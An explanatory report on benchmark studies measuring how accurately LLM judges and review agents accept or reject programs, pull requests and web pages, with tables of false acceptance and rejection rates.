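Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured acceptance decisions directly. They took more than 700 short tasks from three public test sets, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and prepared a correct and a buggy program for each. The judge saw the task description and one program, and had to say whether the code met the requirement. This gives both the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct programs that the judge rejects (1 minus the true acceptance rate).

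Of the three prompts, the short one asked only for "yes" or "no". The second also asked for an explanation. The full prompt asked for the verdict and then, if it was "no", for an explanation of the fault and a corrected program. The table compares the short and full prompts on HumanEval.

| Judge | False acceptance, short → full | False rejection, short → full |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% → 0.0% | 26.2% → 73.2% |
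| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% → 5.5% | 25.6% → 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 6.7% → 4.9% | 35.9% → 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% → 6.1% | 57.3% → 84.1% |

With the full prompt, all five judges accepted fewer buggy programs but also rejected more correct ones. The same happened on MBPP, where GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. On HumanEval, balanced accuracy fell for all five judges, from 86% to 63% for GPT-4o and by about 3 to 8 points for the other four.

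In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 75 of them bad, a reviewer with GPT-4o's error rates on HumanEval would accept about two bad outputs and reject 242 good ones when given the short prompt. With the full prompt, it would accept no bad outputs but reject 677 of the 925 good ones. A worker model would then spend most of its time repairing code that already worked, and could break some of it.

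The likely cause of GPT-4o's rejections is that a prompt that goes on to ask about faults and fixes suggests there is something to fix. The extra writing can't have caused them, because the prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. This also fits with the advantage of reasoning models in *CodeJudgeBench*, since those models analyze the code before they decide.

Jin and Chen categorized 4,190 of the explanations that judges gave for rejecting correct code. In almost half (48.2%), the judge claimed that the logic was wrong, often without a checkable example. In another 14.1%, the judge relied on a requirement missing from the description, in 13.2% it claimed an error at a boundary, and in 11.7% it misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. For the overlap function, a typical false alarm would be a claim that a correct `<` should be `<=`.

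Some of these rejections may be reasonable because, as Jin and Chen acknowledge, a description can allow several behaviours while the reference program implements only one. The low false acceptance rates may also not carry over to code written by a worker model. Most of the buggy programs are correct except for a small fault, but a worker model can go wrong in other ways, such as choosing a plausible algorithm that fails on rare inputs.

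The models often misdiagnosed the bug even when they were right to reject the program. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected a buggy HumanEval program, it described the symptom correctly 97.5% of the time but named the right type of bug only 65% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B named the right type 44% of the time. GPT-4o graded the explanations, so these percentages also depend on a model's judgment. If they are roughly right, a worker model that follows the reviewer's explanation will often try to fix the wrong thing.

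### What running the code adds

Jin and Chen then checked the rejections by running tests. When a judge rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on the test set's own tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If both passed and behaved the same, the fix was unnecessary, so the rejection became an acceptance. It also became an acceptance if only the original passed. If only the fix passed, the rejection stood. If both failed, the system went back to the original tests and let the judge reconsider up to twice. The table gives averages over the five judges, all with the full prompt.

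| Test set | False rejection, before → after | False acceptance, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

Running the code removed more than half of the false rejections and let through only a few more buggy programs. But the comparison favours test runs, because the tests came with the tasks and the correct programs were expected to pass them. A team that already had such tests could run them first and skip the judge. Since the code is run only after the judge rejects a program, this method does little to catch buggy programs the judge accepts.

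The remaining false rejections probably come in part from the extra tests. GPT-4o had to work out the right output from the description, and a wrong expectation makes a correct program fail. In *CodeJudgeBench*, even the best judge chose the wrong test in about a fifth of the pairs. Running model-written tests shows what a program does, but whether that counts as correct still depends on how the model read the description.

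Before any tests were run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 36% of the correct HumanEval programs in the first experiment and 46% in the second, although both used the full prompt. The paper does not explain the difference. Even an error rate measured on 164 programs can vary by ten points between experiments.

### Why some judges reject too much and others accept too much

These judges mostly erred by rejecting good code, whereas the judges of student feedback in Jain and colleagues' study accepted nearly everything, including most of the bad comments. Some judges of code also accept too much. *On the Effectiveness of LLM as a judge for Code Generation* (2026) compared judges with human assessments. Zhao and colleagues, summarising its results, write that smaller and open models often passed incorrect code, while large proprietary models such as GPT-4 Turbo were the most reliable.

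A judge's error rates depend on how well it can tell good work from bad and on its threshold for rejecting work. The prompt changes that threshold. Jin and Chen's experiment shows this most clearly, because the prompt's wording changed while the programs and the judges stayed the same.

However, a longer prompt does not always make a judge stricter. When asked for an explanation but not a fix, Mistral Small accepted more than twice as many buggy HumanEval programs as with the short prompt (14.6% against 6.7%) and rejected fewer correct ones. Jain and colleagues' judges were also lenient, even though they had to write a detailed analysis before the verdict. Asking for a fix seems to push judges towards rejection most consistently.

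How often a model accepts buggy code also depends on the kind of fault. With the same short prompt, Mistral Small accepted 6.7% of the buggy programs in HumanEval and 40% of those in QuixBugs, a set of classic algorithms with one fault each. QuixBugs has only 40 tasks, so each program counts for 2.5 percentage points, but the difference is too large to be chance. When a fault is hard to see in the text, the judge has little reason to reject the program. A vague task description has the opposite effect, because the judge can reject a program for not meeting requirements that nobody stated.

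Judges also differ in how their verdicts contradict their explanations. Jin and Chen found 61 such contradictions from GPT-4o, and 93% were rejections whose explanation read as if the code was fine. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 147, and 88% were acceptances whose explanation described a defect, the same failure that Anthropic's engineer found in early versions of the application reviewer. A team therefore can't predict from the type of task alone whether a judge will err towards accepting or rejecting code, and has to measure this with its own judge and prompt.

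### A narrow question with the key fact supplied

Judges can be much more reliable when the question is narrow. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, studied whether models invent things when a programming request cannot be met. One request was to use `serde_ultra`, a Rust package that does not exist. A good response points this out instead of supplying code that imports the package.

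The study used 270 impossible requests and 91 similar ones that could be met. Seventeen worker models produced 6,137 responses, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged nearly all of them. Its input was the request, the response and a one-sentence memo explaining why the request was impossible, and it labeled each response a hallucination (something invented), a refusal or a correct answer.

To test the judge, the researchers labelled 138 responses themselves without seeing its verdicts. Where their labels differed from the judge's, they rechecked the response and the rubric before settling on a final label. The judge agreed with the final labels in 94% of cases, with a kappa of 0.91. It recognised 42 of the 45 hallucinations and called the other three refusals, so it accepted no hallucination as a correct answer. It called five of the 52 correct answers hallucinations.

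This is a strong result, although the procedure somewhat favours the judge. The researchers rechecked only the labels on which they and the judge disagreed, so any mistake they shared with the judge would have remained, and any label they changed to match the judge raised the agreement. The paper does not report the agreement before this recheck. The sample is also small. The judge recognised 42 of 45 hallucinations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 98%.

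The memo explains much of the success. Without it, the judge would have to know that `serde_ultra` does not exist. Even DeepSeek V3.2, the largest worker model in the study, invented details for all 22 of the nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. With the memo, the judge only has to check whether the response uses the name or says there is no such package, and does not have to predict what any code will do. For a similar reason, GPT-4's results on the ten mathematics questions in Zheng and colleagues' study improved when the prompt included a solution.

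Agreement was lower when the question was less definite. For each hallucination, the judge also had to classify the worker's behaviour, for example as inventing something confidently, adding a warning, or quietly solving a different task. On the 42 hallucinations that both sides recognised, it agreed with the human label only 67% of the time. But when it had to name the earliest stage at which the hallucination would cause an error, it agreed with the researchers on 29 of 30 responses, which they had labelled without seeing its answers. The judge can therefore make fine distinctions when the text of the response settles them.

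In most of the eight disagreements about the main label, the request could be met, and the worker used a real package but invented one of its functions. The memo covered only whether the task was possible, so it didn't help the judge check the function. When a worker ran out of space and returned no answer, the judge often called this a refusal, apparently misled by a memo stating that the request was impossible. Dasu and colleagues replaced the judge with a fixed rule for these 33 responses.

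An ordinary acceptance check has no memo, because nobody knows in advance what is wrong with the work. But parts of the check can be just as narrow, such as whether every package the code uses exists, which a program can check by looking up the names in a registry. About half of the hallucinations would have caused a failure before the code ran, usually because a package or function did not exist. Another 43% were in code that would compile and run, where the only error was a false claim in a comment, a name or the explanation, such as ordinary working code presented as an algorithm that does not exist. Running that code would show no error, so a reviewer has to compare the claim with the code.

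## How do AI reviewers perform on real code changes?

At work, developers mostly review pull requests to an existing codebase. Each pull request contains the changed lines (the "diff"), a title and a description, and the review ends in a decision on whether to merge it.

Such a change can be wrong even if every line is correct. Suppose the clinic's coding agent opens a pull request that stores all booking times in universal time. The new code works, but a reminder program elsewhere in the codebase still reads the times as local time, so patients get reminders with the wrong time. A reviewer who reads only the diff would see no error, because the reminder program isn't in it.

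Projects also have unwritten conventions. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request in which a human reviewer asked for `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` instead of `IS_COLAB`. Both would have worked, but the first matched the existing code. A maintainer (someone who decides what gets merged) sees the inconsistency at once, but an AI reviewer can't detect it from the diff.

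### From the code change to the posted comments

A review agent usually starts when someone opens a pull request. It collects the changed lines, the code around them and sometimes information about the whole codebase, such as which files depend on one another. A language model then looks for problems. Some agents filter out likely false alarms and rank the remaining findings by severity. Finally, the agent posts a summary or comments on particular lines.

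The simplest review agents call a model once. Others show the model its own review and ask what it missed. Anthropic sells a more elaborate reviewer as part of Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents search for bugs in parallel and verify them before the tool posts anything, and an average review takes about 20 minutes. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* describes a version that runs in an isolated cloud environment and independently reproduces every finding it reports.

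These agents comment on code changes but don't decide whether to accept them. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewer does not approve pull requests automatically. A team that wants to use the comments as an acceptance check has to decide which ones should block a merge.

### How many known problems do the agents find?

To measure detection, researchers need pull requests with known problems. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, used bugs that developers discovered after merging the code. The researchers started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects, with the developers' fixes. For each bug, they traced the lines changed by the fix back to the pull requests that introduced them. They kept a bug if it led to a single pull request and Claude Opus 4.5 judged that a more careful review might have prevented it. This left 174 pull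 requests, each with one known defect.

The agents reviewed the old pull requests without knowing about the bugs. Three AI judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) then compared each review comment with a description of the bug. A bug counted as found if at least one comment identified it. The table gives the average over the three judges.

| Model | One pass | With self-critique |
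|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% |

Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found 8.1% of the defects. The best agents found serious bugs more easily than less serious ones. For example, GPT-5.2 with self-critique found 45.8% of the high-severity defects and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones.

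The set-up probably understates what agents built on these four models can do, because they could not run code or use tools. The tracing method may also pick the wrong pull request, since it finds the last change to a line, which may only have moved faulty code. On the other hand, the bugs and their fixes have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

Zhang and colleagues tested complete code-review products on problems that human reviewers had raised. They had GPT-5.2 turn each human comment into a test that fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. They then had a coding agent revise the code based on each product's review, and ran the tests on the revised code. A passed test meant that the review had led to the change the human reviewer wanted. The final set had 234 tests from 184 pull requests.

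Only 42 of the tests run the code and check its behaviour. The other 192 inspect the source text, for example to see whether a function has the requested name or type.

| Review agent | Comments per pull request | All tests passed | Behaviour tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% | 38.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% | 38.1% |

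Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed as many behaviour tests as Claude Code while making a quarter as many comments. Claude Code passed more tests overall only because it did better on those that inspect the source text. Its extra comments brought no measurable benefit for a team that mainly wants to know whether a change works, although 42 tests are too few to rule out a small one. Together, all four agents passed 41.5% of the tests.

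These tests are strict enough that an agent can notice a problem and still fail for suggesting a different fix. In one pull request, a human reviewer asked the author to replace a length-limited text field with an unlimited one. Claude Code noticed the limit but suggested raising it. The test required the unlimited field, so the finding didn't count. The agents therefore noticed somewhat more of the problems than their pass rates show.

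*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests, half with known problems and half clean. The 500 with problems contain about 950 issues that human reviewers had asked the author to fix. For the 500 clean ones, human reviewers had requested no changes, and the researchers excluded any pull request that later bug fixes pointed back to. A model matched the AI reviewers' comments to the known problems, and its judgments agreed well with those of human experts.

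GPT-5 with PR-Review, a tool that sends the model one carefully designed prompt, did best. It found 35.9% of the known problems, close to the best results in the other two experiments, but 65% of the functional problems, such as wrong logic. Most of the problems in this set concerned the code's structure or wording, where reviewers' preferences differ. An agent can therefore miss most of what human reviewers ask for and still catch many of the faults that affect users.

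### Finding more means more false alarms

In the same experiment, higher detection came with more false alarms, meaning comments that matched none of the known problems. The table below converts the published rates into counts for all 1,000 pull requests.

| Model used with PR-Review | Known problems found (of 950) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 132 | 650 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 220 | 1,100 |
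| GPT-5 | 341 | 1,980 |

A team that switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5 would catch 121 more problems but also have to read about 880 more false alarms, or about seven for each additional problem. Seven false alarms may be worth reading to find a functional fault, but not to find a poorly named variable.

Combining repeated reviews gave a better trade-off between finding problems and raising false alarms. When Zeng and colleagues ran one model five times on the same pull requests, only 27 of the known problems turned up in every run. They therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten reviews of each pull request and merge them into one. The share of known problems it found rose from 13.9% to 30.4%, while the share of its comments that matched a known problem stayed at about 17%, or about five false alarms for each additional problem.

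It is less clear how many useless comments self-critique adds. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which reports an earlier version of the experiment with SWE-bench bugs, suggests that it adds many. Self-critique raised GPT-5.2's detection rate from 27.0% to 32.8%, but the share of useful comments fell from 83.6% to 66.1%. By the paper's definitions, the agent found ten more defects and posted about 160 more useless comments. With GPT-5-mini, it found 16 more defects and posted about 550 more useless comments.

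The newer version did not reproduce the loss of usefulness. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge in both cases, GPT-5.2's detection rose by a similar amount, from 26.4% to 32.2%, but the share of useful comments also rose, from 81.7% to 89.5%. Only the improvement in detection therefore looks solid.

### How many of the comments are wrong?

Estimates of the share of wrong or useless comments range from less than 1% to about 85%, largely because the sources count different things.

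The highest figures come from Zeng and colleagues, who counted every comment that matched no known problem as false. Some of these comments may be correct observations that the human reviewers never made. But when the researchers examined 100 false alarms about functional problems, they traced nearly all to weaknesses of the AI reviewer. In 48 cases it ignored the surrounding code. For example, it warned that a line would fail if a variable had the wrong type, although the same change had just created that variable with the right type. In 17 cases it treated a large modification as inherently risky, in 16 its feedback was too vague to act on, and in 13 it lacked knowledge of the project's or field's conventions.

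Zhang and colleagues read a sample of 92 comments from six pull requests, with access to the code, and found 77 (84%) useful. Their standard was more generous, since a comment counted if it pointed out a valid issue or suggested an improvement. Their agents were also newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference between the two studies probably reflects both the looser standard and some real progress.

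AI judges do not settle the matter. Pereira and colleagues had their three judges label each comment as a hit on the known bug, another valid suggestion, or noise. They define the usefulness rate as

U = (hits + valid suggestions) / all comments

For the same comments by GPT-5-mini (one pass), this rate was 95.5% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36.6% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The prompt told the judges to choose "noise" only for comments that were really annoying or unhelpful, but they evidently disagreed about which comments were. Three expert developers who labelled 60 comments also disagreed, with any two of them giving the same label in only 48% to 75% of cases.

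The lowest figure comes from Anthropic, which says its own engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect during months of internal use. However, engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it, and a correct comment can still be trivial. The figure also doesn't measure how many defects the reviewer missed.

An AI reviewer can write mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. In the experiment by Pereira and colleagues, Gemini Code Assist had a usefulness rate of 78%, averaged over the three judges, but missed about 92% of the known defects. A team would not discover the missed defects by asking its developers whether they like the comments.

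### Turning comments into a verdict

The results of Zeng and colleagues suggest that the simplest rule, rejecting every change that receives a comment, would work badly. They report how often PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on all pull requests and, separately, on those with known problems. These rates imply that it posted about 1.3 comments per pull request on clean changes and about the same number on changes that needed work, so the number of comments gave almost no information about whether a change was good.

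Findings also become more common as changes get larger. Anthropic reports that its reviewer finds issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, and averages 7.5 issues per pull request. For those with fewer than 50 changed lines, the figures are 31% and 0.5. Larger changes contain more faults, but a rule that blocks a change for any finding would send back most large changes, whether or not the findings matter. Blocking only for severe findings is more sensible, provided that the reviewer's severity ratings are reliable.

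Sending a change back for repair does not solve the problem of missed defects. PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro found 38% of the problems in changes with one known problem, but only 9% in changes with five or more. It found between 0.4 and 0.7 problems per change, regardless of how many there were. If a worker model fixes every problem the reviewer reports, a change with many problems will still have most of them, and the next review will raise new false alarms.

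Pereira and colleagues conclude that review agents should assist human reviewers and not decide what gets merged. Yet in the popular GitHub projects described earlier, some agent-written pull requests have already been reviewed only by agents. Benchmarks cannot measure how much harm this does. That would require following those changes after the merge and comparing how often developers reverted or repaired them with how often they did so for similar changes that a person had reviewed.

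### What passing the tests leaves out

Many teams treat passing tests as their main evidence that a change is good. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how far this evidence falls short. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the automated tests, and decided whether they would merge each one.

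The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. They did not know which changes came from a model. They accepted 68% of the human changes, and METR's averages imply that they accepted somewhat under 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Dividing the second rate by the first adjusts for the maintainers' strictness and gives a little over half, so nearly half of the AI changes that passed the tests were still not good enough to merge.

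The adjustment is imprecise because it depends on only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate for such changes could plausibly be between about 55% and 80%, which would put the adjusted share of refusals between about a third and just over half.

For each refusal, the maintainers gave one of three main reasons:

- The change did not solve the problem or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code in the project.
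- Its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.

Many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The reasons also varied by model. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

The tests had a high false acceptance rate but rarely rejected good work. The maintainers also looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found a valid fix for only one of those bugs.

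The maintainers ignored the absence of tests they would normally require, which favoured the models. But the models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer can respond to a reviewer's objections and try again. METR therefore does not claim that the models cannot produce changes that maintainers would merge. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

An AI reviewer that accepts a change because its tests pass will repeat these mistakes. To do better, it has to look for problems the tests do not cover. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the agents did relatively well on functional correctness and unusual inputs, but they passed only 7.9% to 27.0% of the tests on maintainability, which includes readability and consistency with the project's practices. The agents are therefore more likely to help with the functional errors that METR's maintainers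 found than with the complaints about quality.

### How do human reviewers compare?

None of the three benchmarks measures how many of the same problems a human reviewer would find. Zhang and colleagues list a human score of 100%, but only because they built each test from a human comment and kept the test only if that comment led the coding agent to a successful fix. Zeng and colleagues also took their known problems from human reviewers, so people would automatically score 100% on that benchmark too.

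The bugs that Pereira and colleagues used have the opposite bias. All of them got past whatever human review the pull requests had received, even though the pull requests averaged about 36 comments each, so the original reviewers would score close to zero on this set. An agent that finds a third of these bugs could add a lot to human review, but someone would also have to read its other comments. With self-critique, GPT-5.2 posted about 1,600 comments on the 174 pull requests, or roughly 28 for every known defect it found.

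A fair comparison would have people and agents review the same changes, with defects that neither group had helped to select. It would also have to allow for disagreement between people. Two annotators who independently checked the problems in Zeng and colleagues' pull requests agreed with a kappa of 0.66, which is good but far from perfect.

Maintainers also disagree about whether to merge a change. The maintainers in METR's study refused 32% of the human changes that their projects had already merged, although they rated about 85% of those changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Many of the refusals must therefore have been over small remaining faults that maintainers can reasonably disagree about. If an AI reviewer disagrees with one maintainer about such a change, a second maintainer might well disagree with the first one too.

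## How well do models judge web pages and interfaces?

A reviewer of a web page has to judge separately whether it works, looks right, and is easy to use. A clinic's booking form could save every appointment correctly but have a cookie notice covering its submit button on a phone. It could also work and look fine but make patients choose a doctor before they see which days are free, so they have to start again each time that doctor is busy.

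People can also settle some of these questions more firmly than others. Anyone can test whether the form works by using it. Whether it looks right depends on the design the clinic asked for, if there was one. How easy it is to use depends on the user, and experts often disagree about it.

### What can a reviewer learn from each kind of evidence?

| Evidence | Does it work? | Does it look right? | Is it easy to use? |
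|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Contains the buttons and the functions behind them, but the reviewer has to predict what they do | Lists colours and sizes, but the reviewer has to imagine the result | Reveals labels and the order of steps |
| Screenshot | Shows missing elements and visible errors, but no response to a click | Shows one state at one screen size | Shows crowding and unclear labels |
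| Video | Shows the result of the recorded actions only | Also shows motion and transitions | Shows delays and missing feedback along the recorded path |
| Use of the page | Shows the result of any action the reviewer manages to carry out | Shows every state and screen size the reviewer visits | Shows dead ends, silent errors and ways to recover from a mistake |

Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Usability Analysis of Configurator User Interfaces with Multimodal Large Language Models*, chose video for this reason. They had a model review 16 product configurators, which are web tools that customers use to put together a car or a kitchen. One of their 18 criteria is whether users can change an earlier choice without losing the later ones. A screenshot can't show this, and a video shows it only if the person recording went back and changed an earlier choice.

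Using the page gives the reviewer the most information, but it also adds a source of error because the reviewer may click in the wrong place. Some faults also can't be seen from the page. For example, only the stored data would show that the clinic's bookings were never saved.

### Choosing the better of two pages

In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested how often models agree with people about which of two web pages is better. They started with 10,501 requests from a public site where users ask for a web page, see two models' results and vote. They removed duplicates, unclear requests, requests that involved little interaction, and pages that failed to load. They then drew a sample from the rest and labelled it, which left 654 pairs.

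People often disagreed when labelling without fixed criteria. Two of the researchers tried out 100 pairs and agreed with each other on 65% and with the original voters on 53%. Most of the disagreement between the two researchers was about ties, since without ties they agreed on 91%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a rubric for each request, with an average of about 30 yes-or-no requirements covering the page's purpose, visible elements and behaviour. When annotators used these rubrics, agreement between them rose to about 90%.

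The judges saw the request and the code of both pages, plus a screenshot of each page if they could read images. They rated each page from 1 to 5 on 13 qualities, and the page with the higher total won unless the totals differed by one point or less, which counted as a tie. In a second test, the judges rated each page alone, and the researchers compared the totals. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human labels. Always choosing the second page would give 42% agreement.

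| Judge | Both pages together | Each page alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.3% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 59.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.0% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.1% | 59.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54.7% | 45.0% |
| Agent that uses the page | not tested | 60.6% |
| People | 84.6% | not tested |

Much of the gap between GPT-4.1 and people comes from ties. GPT-4.1 agreed with the labels on 83.5% of the 545 pairs with a winner but on only 70.3% of all pairs, so it recognised only about five of the 109 ties. This is partly due to the scoring rule, because two totals of up to 65 points rarely end up within one point of each other.

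Every judge did worse when rating pages alone than when comparing two, as in the earlier experiments with chat answers and programs. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) had already reported the same weakness in multimodal judges generally. Li and colleagues also found that different models usually agreed on more than 75% of pairs when they saw both pages, but on only 50% to 65% when they rated each page alone, so the models seem to apply different standards for what makes a page good.

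People have this problem too. In *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, eight experts scored images one at a time and also compared them directly. The rankings from their scores matched poorly with their direct comparisons.

Models rated single pages more reliably when they used a rubric of yes-or-no requirements. On the pairs with a winner, GPT-4.1's agreement with the human labels rose from 69.7% to 74.5% when it marked each page against the rubric instead of rating it from 1 to 5. Agreement for Qwen2.5-VL 72B, an open model that reads images, rose from 53.4% to 73.4%. Some of this gain may be due to the human annotators having consulted the same rubrics when they labelled the pairs. The rubric made little difference when the models saw both pages together.

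The agent in the table followed a fixed sequence: it received the rubric as its test plan, operated the page through UI-TARS-1.5 (a model trained to click and type on a screen), and counted the requirements it found to be met. It did no better than GPT-4.1 did by reading the code of a single page. The test plans were often too general to distinguish the two pages, or so specific that a small variation made a good page fail. The agent also misread what happened on the screen.

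### Judging without the code or without the screenshot

Li and colleagues then withheld either the code or the screenshot from five multimodal judges. The table gives the average agreement of the five.

| Evidence | Both pages together | Each page alone |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | 60.3% | 53.7% |
| Code only | 66.8% | 56.4% |
| Both | 68.1% | 55.6% |

The judges lost almost eight points without the code, but little more than one without the screenshot. When GPT-4.1 rated each page on its own, it did slightly better without the screenshot (62.7%) than with it (60.9%).

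A reviewer may still need to see the page. The researchers used screenshots to remove pages that came up blank or broken, faults that a screenshot exposes at once. They also removed requests with little interaction, where appearance would have counted for more. The annotation guidelines put working functions ahead of looks unless the request was about design. And each judge saw only the first view of a page, before anyone had clicked anything.

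### Does a single feature work?

A reviewer's preference between two pages doesn't show whether it would accept a broken one. Li and colleagues therefore built a second set of 502 checks, each about a single feature. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the tasks and their expected results. For example, the task "Click the 'Market' tab" should bring up a list of cryptocurrencies. Human annotators then tried each task on the running page and found that the feature worked in 279 cases and failed in 223.

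GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 judged the features by reading the code, while UI-TARS-1.5 tried them out. The paper reports precision, the share of accepted features that really work, and recall, which is the true acceptance rate. The false acceptance rate follows from these figures:

false acceptance rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × (working features / broken features)

For GPT-4.1, this is 0.900 × 0.279 / 0.721 × 279 / 223, or about 43.5%.

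| Reviewer | Precision | True acceptance (recall) | False acceptance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading code | 72.1% | 90.0% | 43.5% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V3, reading code | 69.6% | 93.5% | 51.1% | 73.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the page | 82.4% | 70.3% | 18.8% | 75.1% |

GPT-4.1 and the agent are equally accurate, but GPT-4.1 accepts more broken features and the agent rejects more working ones. GPT-4.1 accepted about 97 of the 223 broken features, compared with about 42 for the agent. The agent rejected about 83 of the 279 working features, compared with 28 for GPT-4.1.

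The code readers' mistakes are consistent with the kinds of fault in the set. In 36% of the failures, the element was on the page but did nothing useful, such as a text field that looked editable and wasn't. A model that reads the code finds the field and a function with a plausible name, and judges that editing works. In another 15%, an earlier step failed. For example, nobody could choose an answer in a quiz because the page couldn't import it. To catch this by reading the code, a model has to follow the whole sequence of steps, not just the part named in the task. Missing elements, which made up 31% of the failures, should be easier to notice in the code.

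The agent's false rejections come from its own mistakes in operating the page. If it clicks beside a button or misunderstands what appears afterwards, the test fails and it reports that the feature is broken. The agent had to answer yes or no. Allowing it to abstain when it couldn't carry out the test would separate its own mistakes from faults in the page. UI-TARS-1.5 dates from 2025, and newer agents may be better at operating a page.

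These errors add up if a page has to pass every check, as in the earlier example of a form with ten requirements. At the rates in the table, and again assuming independent errors, a flawless form would have a 35% chance of passing all ten checks if GPT-4.1 reads the code, and only a 3% chance if the agent tries out the form. A team that used this agent and required every check to pass would send nearly every good form back for repair.

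Both kinds of reviewer also rejected features that worked but had a different name from the one in the rubric. One rubric asked for a row of stars to rate a "Demonstration", and the page had the same row for a "Presentation". The human annotator accepted the row, but the language model and the agent rejected it, even though the instructions were to accept equivalent features. For the booking form, such a reviewer might look for a "Confirm" button and reject a form whose button is labeled "Book now". More detailed rubrics make this mistake more likely, because a good page can differ from the rubric on each extra detail.

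#### Combining the two reviewers

Since the code reader and the agent make different mistakes, Li and colleagues combined their verdicts. For requirements about behaviour, a feature counted as working if either reviewer accepted it. They rated each page alone, then used the combined verdicts to choose between the two pages in each pair. Agreement with people rose from 65.0% to 66.2% with GPT-4.1 as the code reader, and from 66.3% to 67.6% with DeepSeek V3, a gain of only eight or nine pairs out of 654.

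The rule limits the gain because it keeps every false acceptance by either reviewer. A rough calculation for the single-feature checks illustrates the choice, assuming that GPT-4.1 and the agent make independent errors.

| Rule | Working features accepted | Broken features accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer accepts | 97% | 54% |
| Both reviewers accept | 63% | 8% |

For an acceptance check, the second rule is much safer but rejects over a third of the working features. It may be better to treat disagreement between the two reviewers as a reason to look again. On these assumptions, they would disagree on about 39% of the checks, which a person or a second test could settle. About 91% of the features that both accept would work.

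### Agents that search for defects

Those 502 checks specified which feature to test and what should happen. With a new booking form, the reviewer has to decide both, and it will miss any fault it doesn't test for.

*WebTestBench* (2026) requires an agent to decide what to check in a web application. The agent receives a user's request and the finished application, and writes a checklist of properties that it can verify by using the application. It then tests every item by clicking and typing, and marks each as a pass or a fail. The benchmark is meant for people who create applications by describing them to a model and don't have the skills to check the result.

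The success rates of the two stages multiply, so if a checklist covers 80% of the faults and the agent correctly fails 80% of the faulty items, it finds 64% of the faults. Even an agent that ran every test perfectly would miss the 20% that the checklist leaves out. For the clinic, "the form shows a confirmation" is an easy item to think of, but "two patients can't book the same slot" requires some idea of what the form is for.

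*WebTestPilot* (2026) uses planted bugs instead, so the researchers know what is broken and don't need human labels. Its benchmark contains four open-source web applications, each at least five years old, with more than 50 contributors. But a single bug in a mature application may differ from the faults of a page that a model has just written, where buttons may do nothing and whole sections may be missing. Jin and Chen's buggy programs raised the same doubt about code reviewers.

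### Does the page look right?

A reviewer can judge appearance much more precisely if it has a design to compare the page with. *WebVR* (Dai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) contains 175 tasks of this kind. The worker model receives a video of a web page and its images, and has to write code that recreates the page. A program then opens the result in a browser and records a new video while scrolling through the page and moving the pointer over its elements.

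The judge receives this recording, the code and a rubric of 32 to 248 criteria. Each criterion concerns one visible property, such as whether a heading exists, is in the right place, or whether a button changes when the pointer is over it. The page's score is the share of criteria it meets.

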